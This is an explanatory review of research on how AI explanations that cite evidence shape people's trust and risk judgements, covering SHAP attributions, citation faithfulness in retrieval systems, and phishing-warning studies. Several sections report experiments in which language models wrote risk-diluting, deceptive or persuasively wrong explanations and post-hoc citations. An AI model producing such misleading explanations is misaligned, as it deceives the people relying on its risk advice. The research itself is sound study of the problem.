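# How AI explanations that cite evidence shape people's judgements of risk

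## What does it mean for an AI explanation to cite evidence of risk?

Many AI systems estimate risk for people who must act on the estimate. They may estimate the chance that a message is a scam, that a borrower will default, or that two drugs are dangerous together. A score alone gives people little information, so developers add a short written explanation, which often cites evidence. The evidence may be a detail of the case, such as an applicant's income, or an outside document, such as a medical paper. How far a reader can rely on the explanation depends on several properties that are easy to confuse, and a sentence can have one without the others.

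Suppose someone receives a text message, apparently from their bank. Their account "has been suspended", and they must update their account information at once or be locked out. An AI system flags the message and adds this explanation:

> This message is risky because it says an account has been suspended and demands an immediate update. Criminals often use that kind of pressure to get banking passwords.

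The same system could also have produced this one:

> This message may be part of a routine security procedure. Banks often suspend accounts briefly and ask customers to update their details to prevent fraud.

Both explanations cite the same two phrases. The warning explanation describes them as signs of phishing, in which a criminal impersonates a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. The reassuring explanation is risk-diluting, meaning it cites the warning signs but describes them as harmless or uncertain. The example is adapted from *Grounded but Misleading* (2026) by An, Ng and colleagues, who had a language model write both kinds of explanation for an experiment on how people rate them.

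### From the detector to the reader

In an explanation like this, one system describes another system's output. A detector, trained on examples of scams and harmless messages, scores a message. An attribution method identifies which parts of the message moved the score, and a language model turns those parts into prose. A person then reads the prose, judges the risk and acts on that judgement. In the system that An and colleagues built, the detector is a small language model trained further on emails, text messages and social media posts. The attribution method picks out the ten words that moved the score most, and a much larger model, GPT-5.2, writes the explanation.

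Feature attribution assigns each input a signed number for how far it raised or lowered the score. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from a base value, the score the model would give on average if it knew nothing about the case, and adds one contribution per feature until the total equals the actual score:

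$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for case $x$, $\phi_0$ is the base value, and each later term is the contribution of one of the $M$ features. In an example with invented numbers for the bank message, the base value is 0.20. The suspension notice adds 0.35, the demand for an immediate update adds 0.25, and the bank's correctly spelled name subtracts 0.05. The message's score is 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.75.

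Each phrase's contribution takes some work to calculate, because a phrase can affect the score more alongside others than it does alone. Suppose the suspension notice alone would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.45, the demand alone would raise it to 0.35, and the two together would raise it to 0.80. The credit each phrase gets then depends on which is added first, so SHAP averages each phrase's credit over the possible orders.

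| Order of entry | Suspension notice adds | Demand for update adds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, then demand | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Demand, then notice | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The bank's name subtracts 0.05 no matter when it is added, so it does not affect the averages. This way of sharing credit comes from game theory, and the resulting contributions are called Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only additive method that meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the score; an absent feature must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's number must not fall.

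That uniqueness holds only once someone has decided what it means to leave a phrase out. A method can replace the phrase with a blank, an average, or what typically appears alongside the remaining words, and the numbers may differ each time. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, conclude that none is free of such assumptions. They cite earlier work that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. They also warn against treating attributions as causal effects, which would require further assumptions about how the data arose. The cue that an explanation gives for a score therefore depends on the method and the choices made in applying it.

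A language model can add reasons that are not in the evidence it is given. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave language models a SHAP table listing the four most important features of a prediction, with their contributions and actual values. The models had to put the table into prose, keeping each feature's rank and direction, and suggest why each feature might matter. A checker can compare the rank, direction and values with the table, but not the suggested reasons, which the researchers call assumptions. In one of their examples, a football team's many fouls lower its predicted chance of an award "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated", a reason that does not appear in the table.

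The two explanations of the bank message differ mostly in this added part. One adds that criminals use pressure and the other that banks suspend accounts, and both statements are true. But the attribution puts a plus sign in front of 0.35 and 0.25, and the risk-diluting explanation leaves it out. A bare list of influential phrases would make it easy to omit the sign. An and colleagues rank words by the size of their attribution regardless of sign, so the ranking alone does not show whether each word raised or lowered the model's score.

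### Case cues and external sources

The suspension notice is a case cue, a detail of the case that the explanation points to. An explanation can also cite an external source, a document outside the case, such as a page on the bank's website. Either kind of evidence supports the statement attached to it if, read by itself, it gives good reason to accept that statement, but the two kinds must meet different conditions to do so.

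When an explanation cites a case cue, such as a phrase in a message, the reader can see that the phrase is there but still has to judge how strongly it suggests a scam. It is evidence of a scam to the extent that it appears more often in scams than in harmless messages, which depends on the harmless messages used for comparison. Few ordinary texts from friends announce a suspended account, but genuine security notices may. The user study in *PiMRef* (2025), a work on detecting targeted phishing emails, took its five harmless emails from real account-security notifications because their urgent tone resembles phishing. Urgency alone is a rather poor way to tell real messages from fake ones in a set like that.

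When an explanation cites an external source, it can be checked against what the document states. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test whether an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. Their example is a paragraph giving George Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the paragraph never gives his age, because a reader can work it out. A statement copied from a mistaken web page also passes, since the test doesn't assess source quality, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to separate measures.

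Suppose the warning's explanation linked to a help page where the bank says it never asks customers to update their details by text. The page would support the claim about the bank's practice, but the reader would also need the case cue, the request to update, to conclude that this particular message is fake. Explanations of risk often need both kinds of evidence, and an explanation can give sound evidence of one kind while leaving out the other.

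### Four properties of an explanation

Surface citation is the least demanding property. It requires only that the explanation mention or link to evidence, regardless of what it says about that evidence. A program can check for it by searching the text for relevant phrases or links. Some papers, including An and colleagues', call it lexical grounding. Support, as above, is how strongly the evidence backs the attached statement. Faithfulness means that the explanation reports what actually drove the system's output. Semantic agreement (or semantic alignment) means that the explanation interprets its evidence as pointing to the intended inference, the risk conclusion that the underlying system reached and the explanation should convey. For the bank message, the intended inference is that the message is probably a scam.

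The table applies the four properties to different explanations of the bank message. We also assume that the message came from a foreign mobile number, which the detector never processes because its only input is the wording.

| Explanation | Surface citation | Support | Faithfulness | Semantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspension notice and urgent demand are typical of phishing. | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
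| The suspension notice and urgent demand are routine bank security. | Yes | Weak | Right phrases, wrong direction | No |
| It came from a foreign mobile number, so it is probably a scam. | Yes | Fairly strong | No, the detector never had the number | Yes |
| It names your bank, so it is probably a scam. | Yes | Weak | No, the name lowered the score | Yes |

Every row has surface citation, so that property alone does little to distinguish them. The foreign number is the best evidence in the table, but it had no part in the score. The bank's name illustrates a sign error, where an explanation reports that a factor raised the risk when the attribution shows that it lowered it, or the reverse. An explanation can also be faithful without support. If the scams in the training data contained more exclamation marks, a detector might score messages largely on punctuation. An explanation that cited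 punctuation would then be faithful, even though punctuation is weak evidence of a scam.

Readers are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation matched its reasoning would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would decide better, although the highlights had nothing to do with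 how the system reached its answers. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. That suits the risk-diluting explanation, which correctly identifies the phrases that mattered but misstates their effect.

When an AI system cites an external document, faithfulness depends on whether the system used that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that retrieve documents and then answer a question with citations. Asked for the capital of Germany, a language model may have learned "Berlin" in training and afterwards attach a retrieved document that confirms it. The document supports the answer, but the citation is not faithful because the document did not influence the answer. If the model instead attaches a document about Berlin's nightlife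 because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is neither supported nor faithful. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness does not require support, so an explanation from the detector that relies on exclamation marks can be faithful even if exclamation marks are poor evidence.

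Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can be moved away from its original source. A model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model first correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, though the Ledger article was still available. Because the answer was still right, a reader who saw only the second version would have had to open the source to notice a problem. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent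 of claims; on a fourth set, based on web pages, the figure was 2.9 per cent. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, so these rates may not carry over to the leading systems.

Readers who open a cited source can check whether it supports the AI's claim, but not whether the AI used it to produce that claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce identical text whether it took a fact from the document or from memory. The paper therefore intervenes on the model's internal components to find the ones that influence citing.

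### When the system's conclusion is wrong

The intended inference is the system's conclusion, which can be wrong even when the explanation of it is accurate. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes decision accuracy (whether the output is correct) from explanation accuracy (whether the explanation correctly describes how the system arrived at that output).

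If the bank had in fact suspended the account and sent the message, the warning explanation would still have semantic agreement, but it would lead the reader to a false belief. The risk-diluting explanation would lack semantic agreement but happen to be right. An and colleagues avoided this problem by using only scam messages that their detector had classified correctly, so playing down the detector's warning always meant playing down a real scam. Nobody can filter messages that way outside an experiment. Their detector makes some mistakes, scoring about 0.94 on its test data on a measure where 1 is perfect, and an explanation that faithfully conveys a mistake will make it more persuasive. Semantic agreement shows whether the explanation conveyed the detector's judgement to the reader, but whether that judgement was justified depends on the detector and the evidence.

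### Risk judgements and the outcomes that studies measure

A risk judgement is a view of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) similarly defines risk as a function of the likelihood of an event and the magnitude of the harm if it occurs. The detector's 0.75 concerns only the likelihood that the message is a scam, not how much the reader could lose, which might be a few pounds or a lifetime's savings.

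People judge how likely a harm is separately from how serious it would be. In *Warning Messages in Crisis Communication*, Rahn, Tomczyk and colleagues (2021) showed 403 people in Germany official warnings, written without AI, about severe weather, a violent attack or COVID-19. After the warning, people in the attack group put their chance of ever being affected at 36 per cent on average and rated the seriousness of the consequences at 3.8 out of 5. The COVID-19 group, which took part in March 2020, gave a higher chance (60 per cent) but a lower seriousness (2.6), a difference that a single question about "risk" would have obscured.

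Research on AI explanations measures at least four outcomes. For the bank message, the first is trust in the answer, or whether the reader believes the system's verdict. The second is the reader's rating of the explanation, such as how clear, helpful or well evidenced (perceived groundedness) they find it. The third is the reader's own risk estimate, meaning how likely they now think a scam is and how bad the result would be. The fourth is what they do next, such as typing in the password, deleting the message or ringing the bank.

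People's opinions of an explanation or a system may not match what they do. A reader might rate the risk-diluting explanation highly for citing the message closely and still delete the message. Another might distrust the system but follow its advice because they have nothing better to go on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They argue that measures of trust do not show whether people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, so detecting it requires knowing both what the person did and what the correct answer was. Of 729 search results, 22 papers met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance.

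Ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for the other outcomes. In an experiment on nutrition decisions, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) found that people's preferences between explanation designs may not predict how well they decide with the AI's help. Some later studies measure several outcomes. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) judged whether the AI's answer was correct and separately rated their confidence, their trust and the explanation's helpfulness. The 20 volunteers in *PiMRef* classified each email as phishing, harmless or unsure, which is closer to a risk estimate but leaves out severity. An and colleagues collected only ratings of the explanations, so their experiment does not show what readers of a risk-diluting explanation would conclude about the message or do with it.

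Even a good measure of a reader's risk estimate would not show what the reader will do. Rahn and colleagues asked people how likely they were to follow the advice in the warnings. Models that combined people's judgements of risk with their age, gender and past experience explained 27 per cent of the variation in those intentions for severe weather, 9 per cent for the violent attack and 5 per cent for COVID-19. Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone intended to comply (the average was 4.3 out of 5), which left little variation to explain. People also stated these intentions while imagining the danger, and they may act differently in a real one.

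## Do citations make people trust an AI answer more?

Citations seem to raise trust in an AI answer, though usually only slightly, and largely without readers looking at the cited sources. Most of the experiments on this question asked people how much they trusted an answer or how credible they found it. None asked how likely or serious a harm was, so the results tell us about trust in the AI rather than perceived risk.

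### One citation, five citations and random ones

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They then rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

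Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. Both gains over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. Individual ratings varied far more than these averages, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Dividing each gain by that standard deviation gives an effect size, Cohen's d, of about 0.16 for one citation and 0.19 for five. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The analysis treated the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the estimates are less certain than they look.

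Some participants got "valid" citations and others got random ones. For the valid citations, the website searched Google for each finished answer and attached the top results, so the cited pages were not the sources of the answers. Nobody checked whether the pages supported the answers. The random citations came from searches for other participants' questions.

After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points over no citations, and that random citations produced 0.268 points less trust than valid ones. The paper does not properly test its abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust. Subtracting the two estimates puts random citations 0.126 points above no citations. The published estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, and if the standard error for this difference is similar, the difference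 could easily be due to chance. The only direct comparison covers random citations that participants had checked. Answers with those citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly lower than the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

The gap between random and valid citations is hard to explain. The two looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, which participants did for only about one cited answer in ten. For those few answers to lower the average by 0.27 points, participants would have had to rate them about 2.7 points lower, but they rated them only about 0.6 points below the level for valid citations. People who had checked a random citation also didn't trust the chatbot significantly less on later questions. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones.

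Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger test with 4,927 US adults. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as inflation, gun control and vaccine schedules. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw them without. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it. References raised credibility and willingness to share, whether or not the links were valid.

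That last result shows that one bad reference among others reduces trust in an answer only slightly, but not that wholly false references work as well as real ones. To make the "invalid" version, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or invented one in each of seven of the nine answers. The other two already contained invented references, so they were the same in both versions. The benefit of references also varied by subject. It was significant for questions about inflation, jobs and police oversight, but not for those about vaccines or healthcare.

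### Why an unread citation might persuade

Ding and colleagues draw on two theories. The first is the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle of social proof, by which people take others' approval as a sign that something is right. A citation looks like approval from a third party. In the second, which draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, trust is a willingness not to monitor, as when someone leaves their car with a mechanic and goes home. On this view, a citation reassures people because they could check it, but those who do check it show that they trust the answer less.

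The monitoring theory fits the results somewhat better. If citations worked as endorsements, five should persuade more than one, whereas a single link is enough to make an answer look checkable. Ding and colleagues suggest instead that extra citations bring diminishing returns. Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, although this correlation does not show whether checking caused their doubt or resulted from it. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. The participants found answers with citations more trustworthy and felt no need to check the links.

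People may also take a link as a sign that the chatbot did research. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and one said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". That inference would have been wrong for the chatbot in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where the search came after the answer.

Older psychology research suggests that people respond to the form of a reason and pay little attention to its content. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) connect AI explanations to this research in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. In its best-known experiment, by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz in 1978, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, worked almost as well as a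 real reason when the favour was small, but stopped helping when the favour was bigger.

Citations sometimes seem to work in the same way. In one exchange described in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a chatbot answered a question about using AI in the classroom with references that mostly had little to do with teaching, and evaluators still rated the references positively. But reassuring text alone doesn't always increase trust. Li and Aral showed another group a general account of how Google's AI search works, including its use of "high-quality web results", and on average it didn't affect trust.

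### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Unlike a citation number alone, an explanation can use a citation to argue for a conclusion, including a false one. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong, and the model was instructed to defend the wrong ones persuasively. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they based the rating mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else.

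In the roughly 65 per cent of trials where participants based their rating on the explanation, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right ones 4.59, a difference that was not significant. A participant who knew that an answer was wrong would probably have credited their own knowledge, so this comparison leaves out many of the errors that people detected. In trials where participants did rely on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Over all trials, wrong answers scored about 0.37 points lower than right ones, at roughly 4.43 against 4.81. People noticed some of the errors, but on average they still rated well-defended wrong answers above the middle of the scale.

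The gap between scores for right and wrong answers varied widely by subject. In politics and history, wrong answers averaged 3.71 and right ones 5.00. In biology and medicine, wrong answers averaged 5.10, higher than the 4.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that factual subjects suit explanations that sound authoritative, and that people rely more on explanations when they cannot easily verify an answer.

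Explanations in the experiment used one of three kinds of evidence: a citation with statistics, an equation or proof, or a general appeal to what the model had learned. Participants trusted citations with statistics most consistently, and trusted them more than the general appeal in nearly every subject. In one example, an explanation about swallowing named a standard physiology textbook and gave its ISBN. However, the general appeal is a weak comparison, since it offers little more than a claim that the model has seen patterns in data. A citation with statistics also gives the reader an argument, so the reference itself may account for only part of the advantage.

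Fan and colleagues also ranked all 126 combinations of seven kinds of reasoning, three kinds of evidence, three tones and two formats. They scored each combination by how much more people trusted wrong answers than right ones. The highest score was 0.91 points, and the top two combinations both paired citations with a neutral tone. From this and other results, they conclude that misleading explanations persuade most when they look like expert communication.

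The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, because each combination had few trials. Participants rated 5,659 wrong answers and 1,880 right ones. An even split would give each combination about 45 wrong and 15 right. The ratings had variances of roughly 3.6 for wrong answers and 2.8 for right ones, so the standard error of each combination's score would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{3.6}{45} + \frac{2.8}{15}} \approx 0.52$$

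If the choice of strategy made no difference, every combination would have the same true score of −0.37, the overall average. The highest observed score among 126 combinations would then typically be about 2.6 standard errors above that average, at −0.37 + 2.6 × 0.52, or roughly 0.98. The published maximum of 0.91 is therefore about what chance alone would produce.

The combinations with equations or proofs have the same problem. The researchers used them only for questions in mathematics and logic, so each has at most about 20 wrong answers and 4 right ones. These combinations make up a third of the total but fill five of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten. Small samples often land at both extremes, though the low places also reflect how little people trusted wrong answers in mathematics. The finding that people generally trust citations with statistics rests on far more trials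 and does not depend on the ranking.

### From trust to belief

Danry and colleagues measured whether people believed the claims themselves. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict on each one and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, and others also saw explanations by GPT-3, an early language model.

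For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict accounted for most of the change in belief, and the explanation increased the verdict's effect by a little over 40 per cent.

These explanations seldom cited a document, but they did point to facts. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of abortion and other reproductive healthcare, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI called the headline true on the grounds that the organisation had announced a national bus tour. Even a real tour would not show that the event existed. Participants seem to have noticed some such gaps. They believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the facts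 in a deceptive explanation would not have established the verdict, even if true, than when they would have.

The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the difference may simply arise because honest feedback often confirms what a reader already thinks, which leaves less to change.

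### A large experiment with very small effects

The experiment by Warren and colleagues gives the strongest reason to doubt that citations matter much. In it, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each saw one static screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and was followed by source icons, one of three displays of the AI's confidence, icons combined with wording about confidence, or nothing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the chatbot's responses, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

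Before participants learned whether the answers were right, the type of display explained about 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust. They trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with confidence percentages (d = 0.16), but not significantly more than answers with no display. After they learned, the displays had no significant effect, and participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (d = 1.9).

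Participants initially trusted medical answers less than answers about gardening (d = 0.25) or physics (d = 0.15), whichever display they saw. This caution did little to help them spot errors. Across the three topics, they trusted right answers only slightly more than wrong ones (d = 0.08) before learning which was which, even though the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg and the right one gave 100 mg.

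### Why the results differ

| Study | What each person saw | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Ten live answers to their own questions | Trust in the answer | Small gain from citations |
| Li and Aral | Nine prepared search answers | Credibility, willingness to share | Gain from references |
| Fan and colleagues | 40 exam answers with explanations | Trust in the explanation | Citations with statistics most consistently trusted |
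| Danry and colleagues | 20 headlines or trivia statements | Belief in the statement | Deceptive explanations strengthened wrong verdicts |
| Warren and colleagues | One screenshot | Trust in the chatbot's responses | No significant gain from source icons |

The first and last rows conflict less than they appear to. Ding and colleagues found a significant but small effect, with a size of 0.16 to 0.19. Judging from the reported statistics, about 520 people in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw source icons and about as many saw no display. Six displays gave fifteen pairs to compare, and after correction for that many comparisons, the difference between these two groups would have had to be about 0.18 to be significant. Their experiment, though larger, could therefore have missed an effect as big as the one Ding and colleagues found. Together the two experiments suggest that a bare citation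 has a small effect on trust, perhaps close to zero in some settings.

Differences in design could explain the rest. Ding and colleagues' participants wanted answers to questions they had chosen, and they could inspect the links. Warren and colleagues' participants saw a screenshot and could not open the sources, so if citations reassure people by letting them check, the icons offered little reassurance. The researchers also note that their participants had no decision to make, and so had less reason to pay attention to the icons. Repetition may matter too, since ten cited answers in a row could make a chatbot seem careful in a way that one screenshot would not. None of these experiments varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

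The questions about trust also differed. Because a citation belongs to one answer, its effect should be clearer when people rate that answer, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, than when they rate a chatbot's responses in general. Fan and colleagues interpret their ratings as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but the on-screen question was how much participants trusted the explanation.

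The evidence on medical topics is mixed. Warren and colleagues found extra doubt, and Li and Aral found no significant benefit from references on vaccines or healthcare, but participants in Fan and colleagues' study gave some of their highest ratings to wrong answers in biology and medicine. The results may differ because an exam question about anatomy poses no danger to the reader, whereas a question about a drug dose makes the reader think of danger. If so, the photocopier experiment is a fair parallel, and when more is at stake, people are less easily satisfied by something that merely has the form of a reason.

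The displays in Warren and colleagues' experiment no longer made a difference once people learned the truth, but outside an experiment people often learn it late or not at all. Someone who ignores a scam warning may learn that it was right only after losing money, and until then they have only their first impression to act on.

### Citations that expose weak answers

Some citation designs can lower trust in poor answers as well as raise it in good ones. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one deliberately poorer than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers judged each pair first without explanations and then with explanations that listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source or described how much of the topic the answer covered. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations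 and in 165 with them.

The three kinds of explanation performed too similarly to rank. Workers switched from the poorer answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons with links for each statement, 23 with lists of passages and 19 with notes on coverage. The paper's introduction describes source attribution (the lists of passages) as the strongest, but the statement-level links came first in its results. Six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results depend heavily on a few people's preferences. The explanations were also always truthful, and when a poorer answer had no sources, workers saw a notice saying so. The gain therefore shows that people respond to an honest label, which is easier than noticing for themselves that a source fails to support a claim. Even then, some workers dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion.

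Citations can also help people judge a claim when they lead to the reasoning behind it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot whose citations pointed to the steps of its data analysis. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct statements seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Showing people the code also made correct statements seem more accurate, but incorrect statements seemed more accurate with code than with citations.

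More detailed evidence can lower readers' overall trust in an AI. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about research papers and shows the evidence for each claim separately. The study's 26 participants trusted the AI less with this display than with an ordinary one (d = 0.44), but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly.

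## Do explanations with evidence change the risk conclusion people reach?

An AI system's verdict often changes what people conclude about a risk, but adding an explanation usually has much less effect. In several experiments on scams and medicine, people decided about as well with the verdict alone as with a verdict and reasons. The clearest exceptions involve phishing warnings. The experiments measured decisions or risk judgements, such as whether people classified a message as a scam, clicked a link, became suspicious of a caller or changed a drug dose.

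Researchers need three groups of people to separate the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of its explanation: one with no AI help, one with the verdict alone, and one with the verdict and the explanation. To isolate the effect of citing evidence, they also need a fourth group that sees the verdict and the same argument without any cited evidence. None of the experiments described below had that fourth group, so they cannot show how much citing evidence adds by itself.

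### Better judgement or more caution?

In an invented example, researchers show people a mixture of scam and harmless messages. Without explanations, people call 70 per cent of the scams risky (hits) and 30 per cent of the harmless messages risky (false alarms). With explanations, hits rise to 84 per cent and false alarms to 50 per cent. Measuring only the hits would make the explanations seem to have worked well, because it would miss the rise in false alarms.

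Signal detection theory separates better judgement from greater caution. It assumes that each message gives the reader some amount of evidence of a scam, and that the reader calls the message risky when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the standard definitions. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence from risky cases and the evidence from safe ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate, then

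$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A negative criterion means people readily call things risky.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
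| With explanations | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |

Sensitivity barely moves, and if anything falls slightly, while the criterion shifts by half a unit. People heed more warnings without judging any better.

More caution can still be worthwhile. If 10 of every 100 messages are scams, the explanations in this example reduce missed scams from 3 to 1.6 but increase the harmless messages that people reject from 27 to 45. That is 18 more false alarms for 1.4 fewer missed scams, which is worthwhile only if a missed scam does at least 13 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might if the message could empty a bank account. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, states the general rule that the best threshold depends on how common each kind of case is and on the benefit or harm of each outcome.

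People can get better at telling scams from harmless messages by copying an accurate detector, but this doesn't help them tell the detector's correct warnings from its mistaken ones, because someone who obeys every warning treats both alike. Cited evidence should help most with this second task, since it gives the reader something to compare with the message.

### The verdict and the explanation in scam detection

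*Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested SmishX, a tool that detects phishing in text messages. SmishX looks up the web domain in a message, follows the link and takes a screenshot of the page it leads to. A language model then turns these findings into a short report with a verdict, reasons and advice. In the main study, 125 people judged ten messages, half of them phishing, before and after reading the report on each one.

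Their accuracy rose from 83.0 to 97.1 per cent on phishing messages and from 59.4 to 88.5 per cent on genuine ones. By the formulas above, sensitivity rose from about 1.2 to 3.1, while the criterion stayed at about −0.35. People became much better at telling the two kinds of message apart, but they were still a little too ready to suspect a message. This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented example.

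This is good evidence that the tool helps, but it does not show that its reasons help, because nobody in the study saw its verdicts without them. SmishX classified 98.8 per cent of messages correctly in the researchers' tests, so people who ignored its reasons and copied its verdicts would probably have improved just as much.

Help from AI doesn't always produce such large gains. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), a paper on messaging scams, AI assistance raised people's accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average across eight scenarios. The gain depended on the scam. It was between 23 and 31 points for a job scam, but 3 points or less for an investment scam and for one that relied on a figure of authority.

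In a master's thesis, *Making Explanations Make Sense*, Katsarakes (2025) had people classify text messages with no AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and one of three explanations: a rule, the features of the message that mattered, or similar past cases. Every kind of AI help improved accuracy, with minimal differences between them. Since the recommendation alone worked about as well as the explained ones, most of the gain probably came from the recommendation itself, although Katsarakes concludes that the presence of an explanation may matter more than its style.

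Some experiments on phishing warnings have found that explanations help more than this. Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, describe an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues that compared generic warnings with warnings that named suspicious features of the email. People clicked through to the phishing site in 20.8 per cent of encounters with generic warnings and 11.8 per cent of encounters with explained ones. Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, gave 150 people either generic or explained warnings about phishing websites. Those who had seen explanations identified phishing more accurately, even when no warning appeared. This suggests they had learned what to look for, though they may instead have become more suspicious in general, which would help them catch phishing sites but also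 make them reject more genuine ones.

By contrast, detailed warnings did no better than short ones in an older field study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). Employees received simulated phishing emails at work with a short warning, a detailed warning or none. Both kinds of warning greatly reduced clicks and dangerous actions.

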